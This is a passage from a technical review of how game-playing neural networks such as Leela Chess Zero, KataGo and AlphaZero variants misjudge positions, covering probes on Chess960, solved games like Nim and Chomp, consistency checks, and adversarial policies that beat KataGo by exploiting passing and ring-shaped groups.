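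"Safety prior" therefore describes the errors well but only partly explains them. The experiments show that the last layer often reverses the right choice and that pushing against cautious moves undoes many of these reversals. They don't show which activity represents safety or how it overrides the solution, and the team acknowledges that it can't explain the mechanism precisely. Patching that activity between a position where caution is right and a closely matched one where it is wrong would test the explanation more directly.

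### What the value head gets right

Both the policy head and the value head miss the win in the forgotten puzzle positions. The value head gives these positions an average of only 21.6% for a win, 42.1% for a draw and 36.3% for a loss. When it evaluates the positions one move later, it gives a higher probability of winning after the correct move than after Leela's preferred move in 97.0% of the puzzles.

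Weighting the value after each legal move by the policy's probability for that move gives an average win probability of 23.0%, close to the value head's direct estimate of 21.6%. More than half of the 23.0% comes from the correct move, to which the policy still gives a probability of 16.9%. A partial win probability on a forgotten puzzle is therefore not evidence that the value head has recognised a forced win.

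The value head is trained to predict the results of games played with search, and its estimate is too low even as a prediction of those games. Weak play does not explain the error, because the training search nearly always ranks the correct move first in these positions, and after that move the value head's own estimate of the chance of winning is about three in four. If the intermediate layers do contain the winning line, the value head gives it too little weight, as the policy head does.

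If the network is right one move later, search can still repair the mistake. When Leela examines only one position, it plays its policy's first choice and solves none of the forgotten puzzles. It solves 53.7% with eight positions, 92.0% with 128 and 99.1% with 2,048. In most of the 49 puzzles that the training search missed, the value head also misjudged the position after the correct move, so the search had little basis for continuing down that line.

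Information about future moves can be decoded from the network, and the policy head uses it, but in forgotten puzzles it does not determine the move. The evidence that the value head uses this information is weaker, because the patching and ablation experiments measured changes in the probability of a move rather than in the value estimate. Repeating them while measuring the value estimate would show whether it depends on the same activity.

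## Chess concepts tested on unfamiliar positions

Almost all the chess probes and interventions described so far used positions from ordinary games, or puzzles taken from them. Testing whether a concept is general requires positions unlike those in training, and Chess960 is an easy source of them. This variant shuffles the pieces on White's back row and gives Black the mirror image. The bishops must start on squares of opposite colours, and the king must start between the rooks so that castling still works. That leaves 960 starting positions, including the usual one. The pawns start on their usual squares, the pieces move as usual, and checkmate still wins. Players can't rely on memorised openings, but a knight on a strong square should be worth about as much as before.

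### Which network the probes read

Two studies from 2025 tested networks trained on ordinary chess on Chess960. Both build on *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024). Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million human games, then trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to imitate Stockfish. One version, the move-value network, predicts Stockfish's win percentage for a given move in a given position. Another predicts Stockfish's best move directly. The largest move-value network, playing without search, reached a rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level.

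Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, probed a 270-million-parameter network from this work. They describe its output as move probabilities, which would make it a policy network, but they record activity for 79 tokens, the separate items in a transformer's input. In Ruoss and colleagues' design, only the move-value version has 79 tokens, while the imitating version has 78. The probed network is therefore almost certainly a kind of value network, which takes the move it is rating as part of its input.

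### Six concepts in standard chess and Chess960

The standard positions came from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection for testing chess engines. The Lichess blogger jomega lists the suite's 1,500 positions under 15 themes of 100 each in *Strategic Test Suite (STS)*, so the six themes that Lomasov and colleagues chose cover 600. For Chess960, they collected 240 positions from high-level games, 40 per concept, and had experts rated above 2200 annotate them.

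They fitted three kinds of probe at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15. The first is a concept vector, a direction in the network's activity like those that Schut and colleagues found in AlphaZero. The second is logistic regression. These two read only the activity at the move's token, while the third, a small neural network, reads all 79 tokens. They used each probe in four arrangements: fitted and tested on standard chess, fitted on standard chess and tested on Chess960, fitted and tested on a mixture, and fitted and tested on Chess960 alone.

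The table gives accuracy in percent for the first two kinds of probe.

| Concept | Concept vector: standard | Concept vector: standard to Chess960 | Logistic: standard | Logistic: standard to Chess960 | Logistic: Chess960 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b or c pawn | 83.3 | 76.5 | 77.0 | 72.5 | 72.2 |
| Advancing the f, g or h pawn | 84.6 | 75.8 | 77.2 | 70.4 | 62.9 |
| Centre control | 77.2 | 72.9 | 70.6 | 69.2 | 65.9 |
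| Knight outposts | 83.6 | 72.4 | 79.6 | 67.9 | 58.9 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 | 71.3 | 72.9 | 63.3 | 61.4 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7 | 74.6 | 81.8 | 72.6 | 70.4 |

The paper's abstract reports a 10–20% drop in accuracy in Chess960, but the drops in its results are mostly smaller. Across the six concepts and three kinds of probe, accuracy falls by 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, with an average of 7.6, and only four of the 18 drops reach 10 points. The relative drops range from 2% to 15%, so they don't match the abstract's figure either.

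Some of the drop in accuracy is probably real, since it appeared for all six concepts with every kind of probe, but its size for any one concept is very uncertain. If a test uses 40 positions with the concept and 40 without, a score near 70% has a standard error of about five percentage points.

### Memorised patterns, or a shortcut in the probe?

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns rather than conceptual understanding. Their results don't establish this, mainly because the probes may have had an easier way to predict the labels than using either memorised patterns or concepts.

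The Strategic Test Suite sorts positions by their best move. One of the suite's two authors, swami (2009), announced the knight theme in *STS (v3.0)* and explained that in every answer the knight moves to the centre, steps back to find a better route, or takes over a weak square in the opponent's position. Players call only the last of these an outpost. The highest-scoring answer is a knight move in all 100 of the theme's positions. Similarly, *Center Control* (2010) specifies answers that post a piece in the centre, with no pawn moves, and the suite's *Advancement of a/b/c Pawns* calls for pushing one of those pawns.

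The network's input includes a move, written as a starting square and a destination. Lomasov and colleagues call it the network's chosen move in the text and the "Best Move" in a diagram. Only a knight can make an L-shaped move, so the two squares are enough to identify a knight move. Suppose the move is the suite's answer and the positions without the concept come equally from the other five themes. A rule that labels a position "knight outpost" whenever the move is L-shaped would get every positive example and all three pawn themes right. Even if every answer in the remaining two themes were a knight move, the rule would score 80%, slightly more than the logistic probe's 79.6%, without using the board position.

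The paper reports no baseline that uses only the move, which would have tested this directly, and no probe on the raw board or on an untrained network. Without these baselines, even the 80% scores in standard chess are weak evidence that the network computes anything strategic.

The two sets of positions were also labelled in different ways. The suite includes positions for which at least two engines chose the same best move after hours of analysis, whereas the Chess960 experts chose positions that clearly showed a concept. If those experts labelled a position as a knight outpost because it contained one, and not because the best move was a knight move, a probe that detects knight moves would do worse on their positions even if the network were no less general. The rules of chess don't determine which label is right, and the suite's own answers are open to dispute. When jomega gave Stockfish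 three seconds per position, it chose a move other than the listed best move in 220 of the 1,500.

If the probes fitted on standard chess had merely learned a correlate that fails in Chess960, probes fitted on Chess960 alone should do better there. The logistic probes fitted on Chess960 did worse for all six concepts, by nine points for knight outposts, while the neural probes did better for all six. Lomasov and colleagues suggest that Chess960 positions are inherently harder for the network to interpret, but the Chess960 probes also had only about 32 positive examples each with five-fold cross-validation, compared with 80 in standard chess. Fitting the standard probes on 32 positive examples as well would have distinguished between the two explanations.

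Results on the mixture of standard and Chess960 positions hint that the network's activity contains more information about the concepts than the transferred probes detected. Averaged over the six concepts, logistic probes scored 76.5% in standard chess, 69.3% when transferred to Chess960, and 75.4% on the mixture. If the mixture contained all 840 positions and accuracy on the standard ones stayed at 76.5%, accuracy on the Chess960 ones was about 73%. This is a rough estimate because the paper doesn't report the two parts separately.

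### Concepts that fade in the later layers

In standard chess, the probes were most accurate in the early layers, typically scoring 70–85% at layers 2 and 5, compared with 50–65% at layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues infer that the later layers drift away from human concepts towards "alien representations".

A network can discard useful information in its late layers, as Leela does with the solutions to some puzzles. But two of the three probes are linear, so the concept may still be present in a form those probes can't detect. A simpler explanation is that the probes identify the kind of move instead of the strategic concept. In the early layers, the activity at the move's token should largely reflect which move it is. By the end, the network has to produce a win percentage from the same token. Such probes would therefore lose accuracy with depth, whether or not the network kept the strategic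 concepts.

The neural probe's results show that a low score doesn't necessarily mean the information is missing. In standard chess, it scored 12 to 17 points lower than the logistic probe, even though it can reproduce that probe by giving all its weight to the move's token. The gap must come from how the team fitted the neural probe, because its input included the information the logistic probe used.

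Schut and colleagues found no comparable decline when they fitted concept vectors to AlphaZero on the same suite. In four late layers, including a value-head layer with only 64 numbers, their vectors satisfied 90–92% of the comparisons between held-out positions. AlphaZero's input contains no candidate move, and Schut and colleagues used a whole layer's activations instead of one token's. The decline may therefore be specific to the transformer, or to the token that Lomasov and colleagues chose.

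### Legal moves in positions outside the training data

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested how a network plays instead of fitting probes. They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to imitate Stockfish's preferred move. Before training, they removed about 2.5 million of 528 million positions because a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of the game, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions arise only when a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece. Because they were removed, the network never saw a board with three white queens during training.

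Nothing stopped the network from choosing an illegal move. Legality is a concept in the strict sense, since the rules always settle it.

| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
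| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Up to 15 white knights with two to four rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The puzzles make the fairest comparison because each normally has only one good move. The network scored about three points lower on puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces. It made only four illegal moves in 1,000 of these puzzles, all with a pinned piece, which has to stay where it is because it shields its king. The puzzles contained 342 positions with a pinned piece. A network that had only memorised which moves go with which boards could hardly do this well.

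Agreement with Stockfish is harder to interpret in the other rows, because a player with three queens often has many winning moves and the network gets no credit for choosing one that Stockfish didn't choose. Measuring how much each move reduced the chance of winning would have avoided this problem.

The legality figure for Chess960 is less impressive than it looks because the pawns stand on their usual squares, so a network that always opened by advancing the d-pawn two squares would make a legal move in every starting position. The network came fairly close to this, advancing the d-pawn or the c-pawn two squares in 695 of the 959 unfamiliar starting positions, while Stockfish did so in 267. The published counts list 851 pawn moves and 74 knight moves, and the other 34 moves were illegal. If those 34 were all attempts to move a back-row piece, nearly a third of such attempts were illegal.

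The same habit accounts for much of the network's agreement with Stockfish. Stockfish advanced the d-pawn two squares in 150 of the positions, so always playing that move would match its choice in 15.6% of them. The network matched it in 22.7%. The network also chose one of Stockfish's ten best moves in 88.8% of the positions, but a starting position has at most 20 legal moves, and about eight are single-square pawn advances that a good player rarely chooses.

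### Full games of Chess960 and Horde

Mészáros and colleagues then entered the network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It scored 61% in standard chess and 36% in Chess960, where each opponent's score rose. The standard games began from textbook openings, and full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for each side in Chess960, so missing opening knowledge can't be the direct cause of the drop. The network must have played worse later, in positions shaped by the unusual start.

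The team also tried Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. The network scored 15% against versions of Fairy-Stockfish, an engine for chess variants, winning 31 of 250 games as White and 45 of 250 as Black. (The paper's text gives 76 wins as Black, but its table shows that 76 is the total for both colours.) Mészáros and colleagues note that as Black the network treated captures as advantageous even though the goal had changed. Capturing undefended pawns is also good play in ordinary chess, so the network could have won these games without recognising the new goal. Its legal-move rate, about 96%, fell much less than its results did.

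The network's Lichess ratings were nearly equal in standard chess (1550) and Chess960 (1571), which Mészáros and colleagues take as a sign that it adapts better against ordinary players than against Stockfish. The comparison is weak because the network's opponents averaged 1572 in standard chess and 2041 in Chess960, and it lost 35% of its standard games but 63% of its Chess960 games. Ruoss and colleagues' 9-million-parameter move-value network had a Lichess rating of 2054 in standard chess but only 1539 in Chess960.

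### What the two studies support together

The studies used different networks, one rating moves and the other choosing them, so the drop in probe accuracy can't explain the drop in playing strength. Together, the results suggest that such networks don't merely recall familiar positions, because knowledge of how the pieces move carries over to boards far from the training data. Good judgement carries over less well, so their strategic knowledge probably depends at least partly on the usual starting position.

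Between these extremes, the evidence doesn't show that any particular strategic concept is a shortcut. Chess960 makes many features of a position slightly unusual at once, and its positions aren't chosen so that a particular concept and shortcut would give different answers. By the middle of a game, the pieces may also have reached ordinary squares.

A stronger test would use concepts defined by the rules, such as whether the player to move can capture the opponent's queen. A program could label hundreds of thousands of Chess960 positions for such concepts without using experts or looking at the best move. Researchers could fit probes on standard games, test them on Chess960, and compare them with probes given only the raw board or only the move. They could then shift one piece so that the queen is no longer under attack, and check whether the network's predicted win percentage changes as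 it should.

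## Value estimates compared with exact answers

Researchers can avoid disputed labels by testing a value head on positions whose exact value they can compute. With perfect play on both sides, every position in chess or Go is a win, a loss or a draw for the player to move. In small games and simple endgames, a program can compute this result by retrograde analysis, which works backwards from finished games. A position is a win if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position, a loss if every move leaves the opponent in a won position, and otherwise a draw. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) lists nine men's morris, Awari and checkers as solved games, and notes that correct endgame moves can be counter-intuitive.

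Exact answers sometimes show that strong programs play less accurately than believed. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KATAGO*, recall that experts thought the two best Awari programs were almost perfect until a complete database showed that they chose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

Self-play games contain mistakes, so an estimate such as 0.6 in a won position may still be a reasonable prediction of the result. Such mistakes are less likely to explain an estimate that strongly favors the losing side.

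### Tic-tac-toe

Tic-tac-toe has so few positions that a program can check them all. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023), Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues trained AlphaZero on 500,000 games with 25 visits per move. With search, it played optimally in 1,000 test games against a perfect opponent. They compared the value head's estimate v with the true value z of every legal position, using the squared error (z − v)².

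Because z is 1, 0 or −1, a value head that always predicted a draw would never have an error above 1. An error above 1 means that one player can force a win but the value head favours the other. An error above 3.5 means that it favours the wrong player with a value above 0.87 in absolute value.

The errors were largest in positions rarely or never visited during training. The average generalization error was 1.44, so always answering "draw" would have been more accurate there. Across all legal positions, about 4% had an error above 3. In one example, the policy head chose a winning move while the value head predicted a loss.

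Search hid these errors for two reasons. A game lasts at most nine moves, so a search of 25 visits often reaches the end of the game, where the rules determine the result. A program that plays well also avoids most of the positions it misjudges.

Grupen and colleagues also report that the policy and value heads often contradict each other, but their measure exaggerates the disagreement. It converts the values of the next positions into move probabilities proportional to eᵛ. Since v lies between −1 and 1, no move can be more than e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as another. A policy head that rightly puts nearly all its probability on one winning move would therefore count as contradicting the value head, even if the values were perfect.

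For larger games, the team made AlphaZero play its least favoured move at every turn. In 100,000 such games of 4-by-4 tic-tac-toe, they found 10,241 endgame positions with an error above 1, and the average error in these was 2.63. In Connect Four they found 52,768, with an average of 2.36. The averages are high partly because the team kept only large errors, but finding this many shows that such errors are easy to find once play departs from AlphaZero's usual moves.

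### Nim and the nim-sum

In tic-tac-toe, nobody can say exactly which concept the value head lacks, but in Nim a single concept is enough to evaluate every position. Two players take turns removing one or more counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

To find the winner, write the heap sizes in binary. Under each column, write 1 if the column contains an odd number of 1s and 0 if it contains an even number. The result is the nim-sum, and the operation is called xor. For heaps of 3, 4 and 5:

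011 xor 100 xor 101 = 010

The player to move can force a win exactly when the nim-sum is not zero. Here the winning move is to reduce the heap of 3 to 1, because 001 xor 100 xor 101 = 000. The opponent must then change one heap, which changes at least one column and makes the nim-sum non-zero. The first player can always restore it to zero, and so eventually takes the last counter.

Each binary digit of the nim-sum shows whether the number of 1s in that column is odd or even, so changing one bit of a heap size can change who wins. With perfect play, the player to move loses from heaps of 1, 4 and 5 but wins from heaps of 1, 4 and 4.

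Knowing the sizes of only some heaps also doesn't help predict the result. Suppose three heaps each hold between 0 and 7 counters, with every size equally likely. Whatever the sizes of the first two, exactly one of the eight possible sizes of the third gives a nim-sum of zero, so the chance of a loss is still one in eight. In chess or Go, by contrast, a player who is ahead on half the board is more likely to win, and training can improve a network's rough estimate in small steps.

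In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) tested whether AlphaZero's method could learn the nim-sum anyway. Their network, an LSTM with 128 hidden units, read its input one item at a time. The input showed each counter as a 1 or a 0, with markers between the heaps. They trained the network on batches of 100 self-play games and counted a value as correct if it was positive in won positions and negative in lost ones. The last column of the table follows from the nim-sum.

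| Starting heaps | Legal positions | Visits per move | Value accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "win" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 3,840 | 50 | 90% | 90.0% |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 | 46,080 | 60 | Over 60% | 92.5% |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 | 645,120 | 100 | About 50% | 93.6% |

Zhou and Riis conclude that with seven heaps the value network did no better than random guessing. The results look even worse when compared with always answering "win". With five heaps, for each of the 384 arrangements of the four smaller heaps, exactly one of the ten possible sizes of the largest heap gives a nim-sum of zero. Only 10% of the positions are therefore lost, so always answering "win" would also score 90%.

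For six and seven heaps, accuracy was measured on 10,000 random positions. If those positions were sampled uniformly, the value network did far worse than it would have by always giving the same answer. This may be because each self-play game has one winner and one loser, so wins and losses are about equally common in training. Separate scores for won and lost positions would have made the results much easier to interpret.

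The five-heap network valued the position after the winning first move at 0.97 and the position after a losing alternative at −0.89, so it had learned something, at least about positions near the start of the game. But with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the policy head gave a probability of 97.4% to taking eight counters from the largest heap, when the only winning move is to take seven. After 4.2 million visits, the search had tried the winning move about nine times.

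With seven heaps, the values after every opening move were close to zero and the policy head hardly distinguished between the moves. Even after 4.2 million visits, the search gave no winning move more than about 1% of them. (One of the three moves that the paper lists as winning, taking seven from the heap of 9, actually loses. Taking three wins.)

### Winning without the concept

Zhou and Riis distinguish a "champion", which gets the best possible result from the usual starting position, from an "expert", which plays correctly in any position that can arise. One of their examples has a heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. The first player wins by taking the whole heap of two. After that, every turn removes a single counter, and the choice of heap doesn't affect the result. An agent that memorised this one move would win every game it started, even if its value head couldn't distinguish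 an odd number of heaps from an even one.

They ran two controls to test whether parity was the obstacle. In one, they replaced the five-heap network with lookup tables that store a separate policy and value for each position. The tables reached about 80% accuracy on both, which was roughly twice the network's accuracy for the policy but about the same for the value. This control therefore supports their explanation much better for the policy head than for the value head.

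In the other control, each player owned certain heaps and could take counters only from those. The network learned the best policy within ten rounds of training. But the best policy in this version is always to take one counter, so the two games differ in much more than parity. A policy head could learn that rule without comparing the heaps.

Chess can also contain small Nim-like problems, usually in endgames where neither side wants to move first. Zhou and Riis built one from pawns and gave it to Leela. The policy head put 50.4% on a losing move and 20.7% on the winning one. As in the forgotten puzzles, the value head judged the positions one move later correctly, rating the position after the winning move at 90.3% and the one after the losing move at 18.4%. Search corrected the choice after three visits.

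### Solver labels in Connect Four and Chomp

A network that learns a concept badly from self-play might learn it better from exact answers. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) tried this with two games in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*. In Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns and try to line up four. In Chomp, a player picks a square on a rectangular grid and removes it along with every square below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the top-left square loses.

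An exact solver exists for Connect Four, and the team wrote one for Chomp. The Chomp solver gives each position a Grundy number, which is the smallest whole number (0 included) that is not the Grundy number of any position reachable in one move. The player to move loses under perfect play exactly when the position's Grundy number is 0. In Nim, the Grundy number is the nim-sum.

The team trained ordinary AlphaZero and a version with an auxiliary signal from the solver. The new version minimises

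policy loss + value loss + λ × auxiliary loss

where the auxiliary loss is the cross-entropy between the policy head's output and a target that puts nearly all its probability on the solver's best moves. The search and the value labels stay the same.

The Chomp experiments also included a version that sees the three most recent positions. This idea comes from *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (2024), which proves a limit on what an agent can do in Nim if it sees only the current position and must answer within a fixed computation time. An agent that also sees recent positions can avoid this limit, because a player who has just made the nim-sum zero only needs to work out how the opponent's move changed one heap.

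The table shows the percentage of moves that matched one of the solver's best moves, in 60 self-play games and in a small sample of random positions.

| Game | Test | Ordinary AlphaZero | With recent positions | With solver labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | Full games | 60.9 | 48.3 | 94.8 |
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | 34 random positions | 50.0 | 17.6 | 100 |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | Full games | 47.4 | 46.3 | 100 |
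| Chomp, 10 by 11 | 35 random positions | 40.0 | 28.6 | 82.9 |
| Connect Four | Full games | 78.5 | Not tested | 84.9 |
| Connect Four | 56 random positions | 58.9 | Not tested | 76.8 |

Solver labels helped in every game, most of all in Chomp. On the 10-by-11 board, the trained agent made no mistakes in 60 full games but chose wrongly in six of 35 random positions, so it was closer to a champion than an expert. Using recent positions didn't help, which Kong and colleagues attribute to the way one move in Chomp can change many rows at once.

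Ordinary AlphaZero made no mistakes in the games the paper shows on *square* Chomp boards, but winning on a square board takes very little knowledge. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the losing corner, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, and then copies each of the opponent's moves on the other line. A network that only compares the two lengths can play the rest of the game perfectly.

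The study measures moves, not value estimates, but it does show that the value labels can be wrong. In ordinary AlphaZero's Connect Four games, 814 positions were lost for the player to move, according to the solver. That player still won from 117 of them (14.4%) because the opponent later made a mistake. Self-play training would label all 117 as wins. In Chomp the share was 3–4%.

### KataGo on solved Go endgames

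Nobody can solve a full game of Go, but some endgames split into separate areas surrounded by stones that neither side can capture. A solver can analyse each area separately and combine the results, even when the solution runs to more than 60 moves. Husna and Müller used such a solver to test KataGo on 22 problems from a book on the mathematics of Go. In each problem, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. The tests also included 22 modified versions with clearer boundaries between the areas, and two larger sets of positions derived from the problems.

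The table gives the percentage of positions in which KataGo's stronger network found an optimal move, averaged over five runs.

| Test set | Positions | Policy head alone | With 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 58.2 | 73.6 |
| Modified problems | 22 | 61.8 | 77.3 |
| Positions from perfect play | 126 | 94.3 | 98.3 |
| Simplified versions of one problem | 371 | 99.6 | 99.7 |

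The two larger sets are much easier. Many of their positions have between four and ten winning moves, and the positions from perfect play become simpler as each game nears its end. Those 126 positions come from only nine problems, so they are far from independent. In matches against the solver from these positions, KataGo kept its win 90.8% of the time using 500 visits per move.

More search did not reliably help. As Husna and Müller raised the limit from 100 to 102,400 visits, the stronger network's success rate rose and then fell. In one problem with a single winning move, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed below 40% for every move, including that one. In another, it gave high estimates to both winning and losing moves. It chose a winning move after about 1,600 visits, then switched to a losing one as the search went deeper.

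Many of the mistakes involve long corridors, which are narrow areas where the exact value of a move depends on the corridor's length. Husna and Müller find that KataGo often prefers a simple capture worth slightly less. This would rarely change the result of a normal game, since few games depend on both half a point and the exact order of the last moves. These puzzles were composed so that both matter, and in that respect they resemble the positions that adversarial programs look for in Go.

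### Consistency checks on Leela Chess Zero

Most chess positions have too many pieces for an exact answer, but researchers can find pairs of positions that must have the same value. If the value head's estimates for such a pair differ by d, at least one of them is wrong by d/2 or more.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied this idea to Leela with 400 visits per position. Its estimates run from −1 to +1. They used four checks:

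- **Rotation and reflection.** Without pawns or castling, a chess board has no direction, so turning or reflecting it changes nothing. The team generated 200,000 such positions with four pieces on each side, applied seven transformations and recorded the largest difference.
- **Swapping colours.** If White and Black exchange positions and the turn changes too, the player to move has the same chances as before.
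- **Forced moves.** If a player has only one legal move, playing it cannot change the value.
- **Recommended moves.** Playing the best move should not change the value either.

The last three checks used 400,000 positions from master games. The table shows how often the difference exceeded each threshold.

| Check | Over 0.05 | Over 0.1 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and reflection | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
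| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping colours | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

Large violations are rare, but 0.09% of 200,000 positions is still about 180. Rotating or reflecting a position changed the estimated chance of winning by up to 69 percentage points. Colour swaps caused the fewest violations, probably because Leela's input already shows the board from the perspective of the player to move, so the network receives almost the same input for both versions.

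The recommended-move check is less strict than the others because Leela may recommend a bad move. In one example, its estimate for Black fell from 68% to 0% after the recommended rook move, which allowed a checkmate. The move may also have changed the position's true value, so the error could be in the choice of move rather than in the original estimate.

The results in the table combine the value head with search. With a single visit, which leaves out almost all of the search, recommended moves changed the value by more than 0.5 in 3.2% of positions. This fell to 0.03% with 400 visits and below 0.01% with 3,200. At 1,600 visits, 0.05% of random pawnless positions had a difference above 0.5. Searching for violations with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered the positions that caused the largest differences, raised this to between 0.2% and 0.5%.

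Consistency checks need no solver, so they work on positions of any size, but they can miss a shortcut. A Go network that judged groups only by counting liberties would give a doomed group the same wrong value in every rotation of the board.

### Three causes of a wrong value

A network may be unable to represent the concept. In a finite game this can only be true of a particular size and design, because a large enough network could store the answer for every position. The nim-sum doesn't need anything so large. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (Garrido Merchán, 2026), a language model wrote all 4,323 parameters of a Nim network without training it. The network relies on the formula

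a xor b = r(a + b) − 2r(a + b − 1)

where a and b are 0 or 1, and r replaces negative numbers with zero. If both are 1, for instance, the result is 2 − 2 = 0. Garrido Merchán checked all 512 positions with three heaps of up to seven counters and found that the network never lost from any of the 448 winning ones. Neural networks in general can therefore represent the nim-sum, though this doesn't prove that Zhou and Riis's LSTM could do so for seven heaps.

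Another possibility is that the network could represent the concept but training doesn't find it. The way to test this is to keep the network and improve the labels. In Chomp, the same kind of network matched the solver far more often once it trained on the solver's moves, so its size was not what had held the policy head back. (Ordinary AlphaZero might also have improved with more than the 7,000 games it played.)

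Training is a likely cause of failure in Nim too. Partly correct rules bring no reward, and the early games produce many wrong labels. Zhou and Riis cite their own earlier finding that a modest share of wrong labels can leave a network doing no better than guessing on parity problems. Training the seven-heap network on correct nim-sums would show whether it could learn them, but neither of their controls did this.

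Finally, a shortcut may be enough for the positions that come up in training. This can be tested by training the same network on different positions. When Grupen and colleagues started tic-tac-toe training games from random legal positions, errors above 3 practically disappeared. The network could therefore represent and learn the right values, but ordinary self-play had provided little training signal for them.

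The evidence on stronger programs does not distinguish between these causes. KataGo's stronger network did better than a weaker one on every set of Go endgames, but it was both larger and better trained. KataGo's preference for simple captures looks like a shortcut, but Husna and Müller did not retrain it on solved endgames to see whether the preference would disappear.

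## How superhuman Go programs lose ring-shaped groups

Ordinary games and random samples seldom reveal a rare error. An adversary is more likely to find one, because its training leads it towards positions that its victim handles badly.

### Training an opponent for one victim

Wang and colleagues trained their adversaries much as KataGo trains itself. The main difference is that the adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo, called the victim, and learns only from its own turns. It can run the victim's network on any position but cannot see or change the network's parameters.

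The adversary's search also differs from KataGo's. On its own turns, it uses the usual rule to choose which moves to explore. On the victim's turns, it draws a move from the victim's policy head. It therefore plans against what KataGo would probably play, even if a better reply exists. This model of the victim is exact when the victim plays without search and approximate otherwise. A more accurate version runs the victim's full search at each of the victim's turns, but the computation required grows with the victim's number of visits.

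A new adversary with random parameters would lose every game to a strong victim and learn little. The team therefore trained it first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one whenever the adversary won often enough. After reaching the strongest network, they gradually raised the victim's search to 131,072 visits per move.

The team's adversaries clearly did not win by becoming better at Go. Such wins would not have revealed a specific weakness. A novice on the team beat the strongest adversary, described later in this section, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The adversary also played over 2,300 games on the public Go server KGS and ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Its search modeled its human opponents as KataGo, but the team doubts that a better model of them would have helped much.

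### The passing exploit

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's policy head playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. Training the adversary took only 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row. Human players then agree on which stones are dead and remove them. The computer rules in these games have no such step, and an area counts for a player only if it contains no opposing stones. The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board. KataGo could have captured the scattered stones but passed instead, so they stayed on the board and most of its territory did not count. In 247 of 250 games KataGo passed and lost. Its value head put its chance of winning above 99.5% after its last move in every game, and predicted an average lead of 134.5 points when KataGo was one move from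 losing by about 86.

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, objected that KataGo would win these games under realistic scoring. Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo had trained on these rules and that they had switched off its optional features for human-style scoring. Its value estimates were therefore wrong, but the errors concern how the game ends and what counts as territory. KataGo may have judged correctly that it could capture every scattered stone, so the exploit reveals little about whether it can tell living groups from dead ones.

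The error was also easy to remove. The adversary could not beat KataGo with 32 or more visits per move. The team then added a hand-written rule that stops KataGo from passing while it has legal moves outside its own pass-alive territory. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

The rule created a new weakness, because in some stand-offs passing is the only safe move. One later adversary learned to set up such stand-offs. It beat the defended version but lost to the original, so any result against the defended version needs checking against the original too.

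### How the ring attack works

Repeating the training against the defended version produced the cyclic-adversary. It attacks a cyclic group, which is a large connected group of stones that forms a ring around other stones. An expert player on the team analysed in detail one of its wins, in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move and the adversary played White.

White opened poorly, and before move 10 KataGo, playing Black, estimated its chance of winning at above 90%. At move 20, White began to build a small square group in one quarter of the board. The group was dead by normal standards. Elsewhere White played close to the edges and left the centre to Black. At move 74, White began using the stones from that group to set up an encirclement. Over about the next hundred moves, Black's stones formed a ring, and White slowly closed in around it.

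The owner of a ring-shaped group can save it by capturing the stones inside, breaking through the stones outside or connecting to a safe group. Until White's move 189, Black had simple ways to save the ring and win by a huge margin. The analyst thinks even someone who had played for a few months might have found them. After that move, Black could no longer save the ring and had no way to recover, though the game went on for another 109 moves.

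In games like this, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the capture. In one randomly chosen game, however, it swung wildly for more than 20 moves during a fight of repeated captures.

Before move 189, Black could still win with correct play, so the 99% estimates were right about the winner under perfect play but poorly predicted what KataGo would do. Once the ring cannot escape and the game depends on it, a 99% estimate is wrong in both senses. To measure how long this stage lasts, the team examined 25 games that KataGo lost with 10 million visits per move, and found that its last chance to win came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture.

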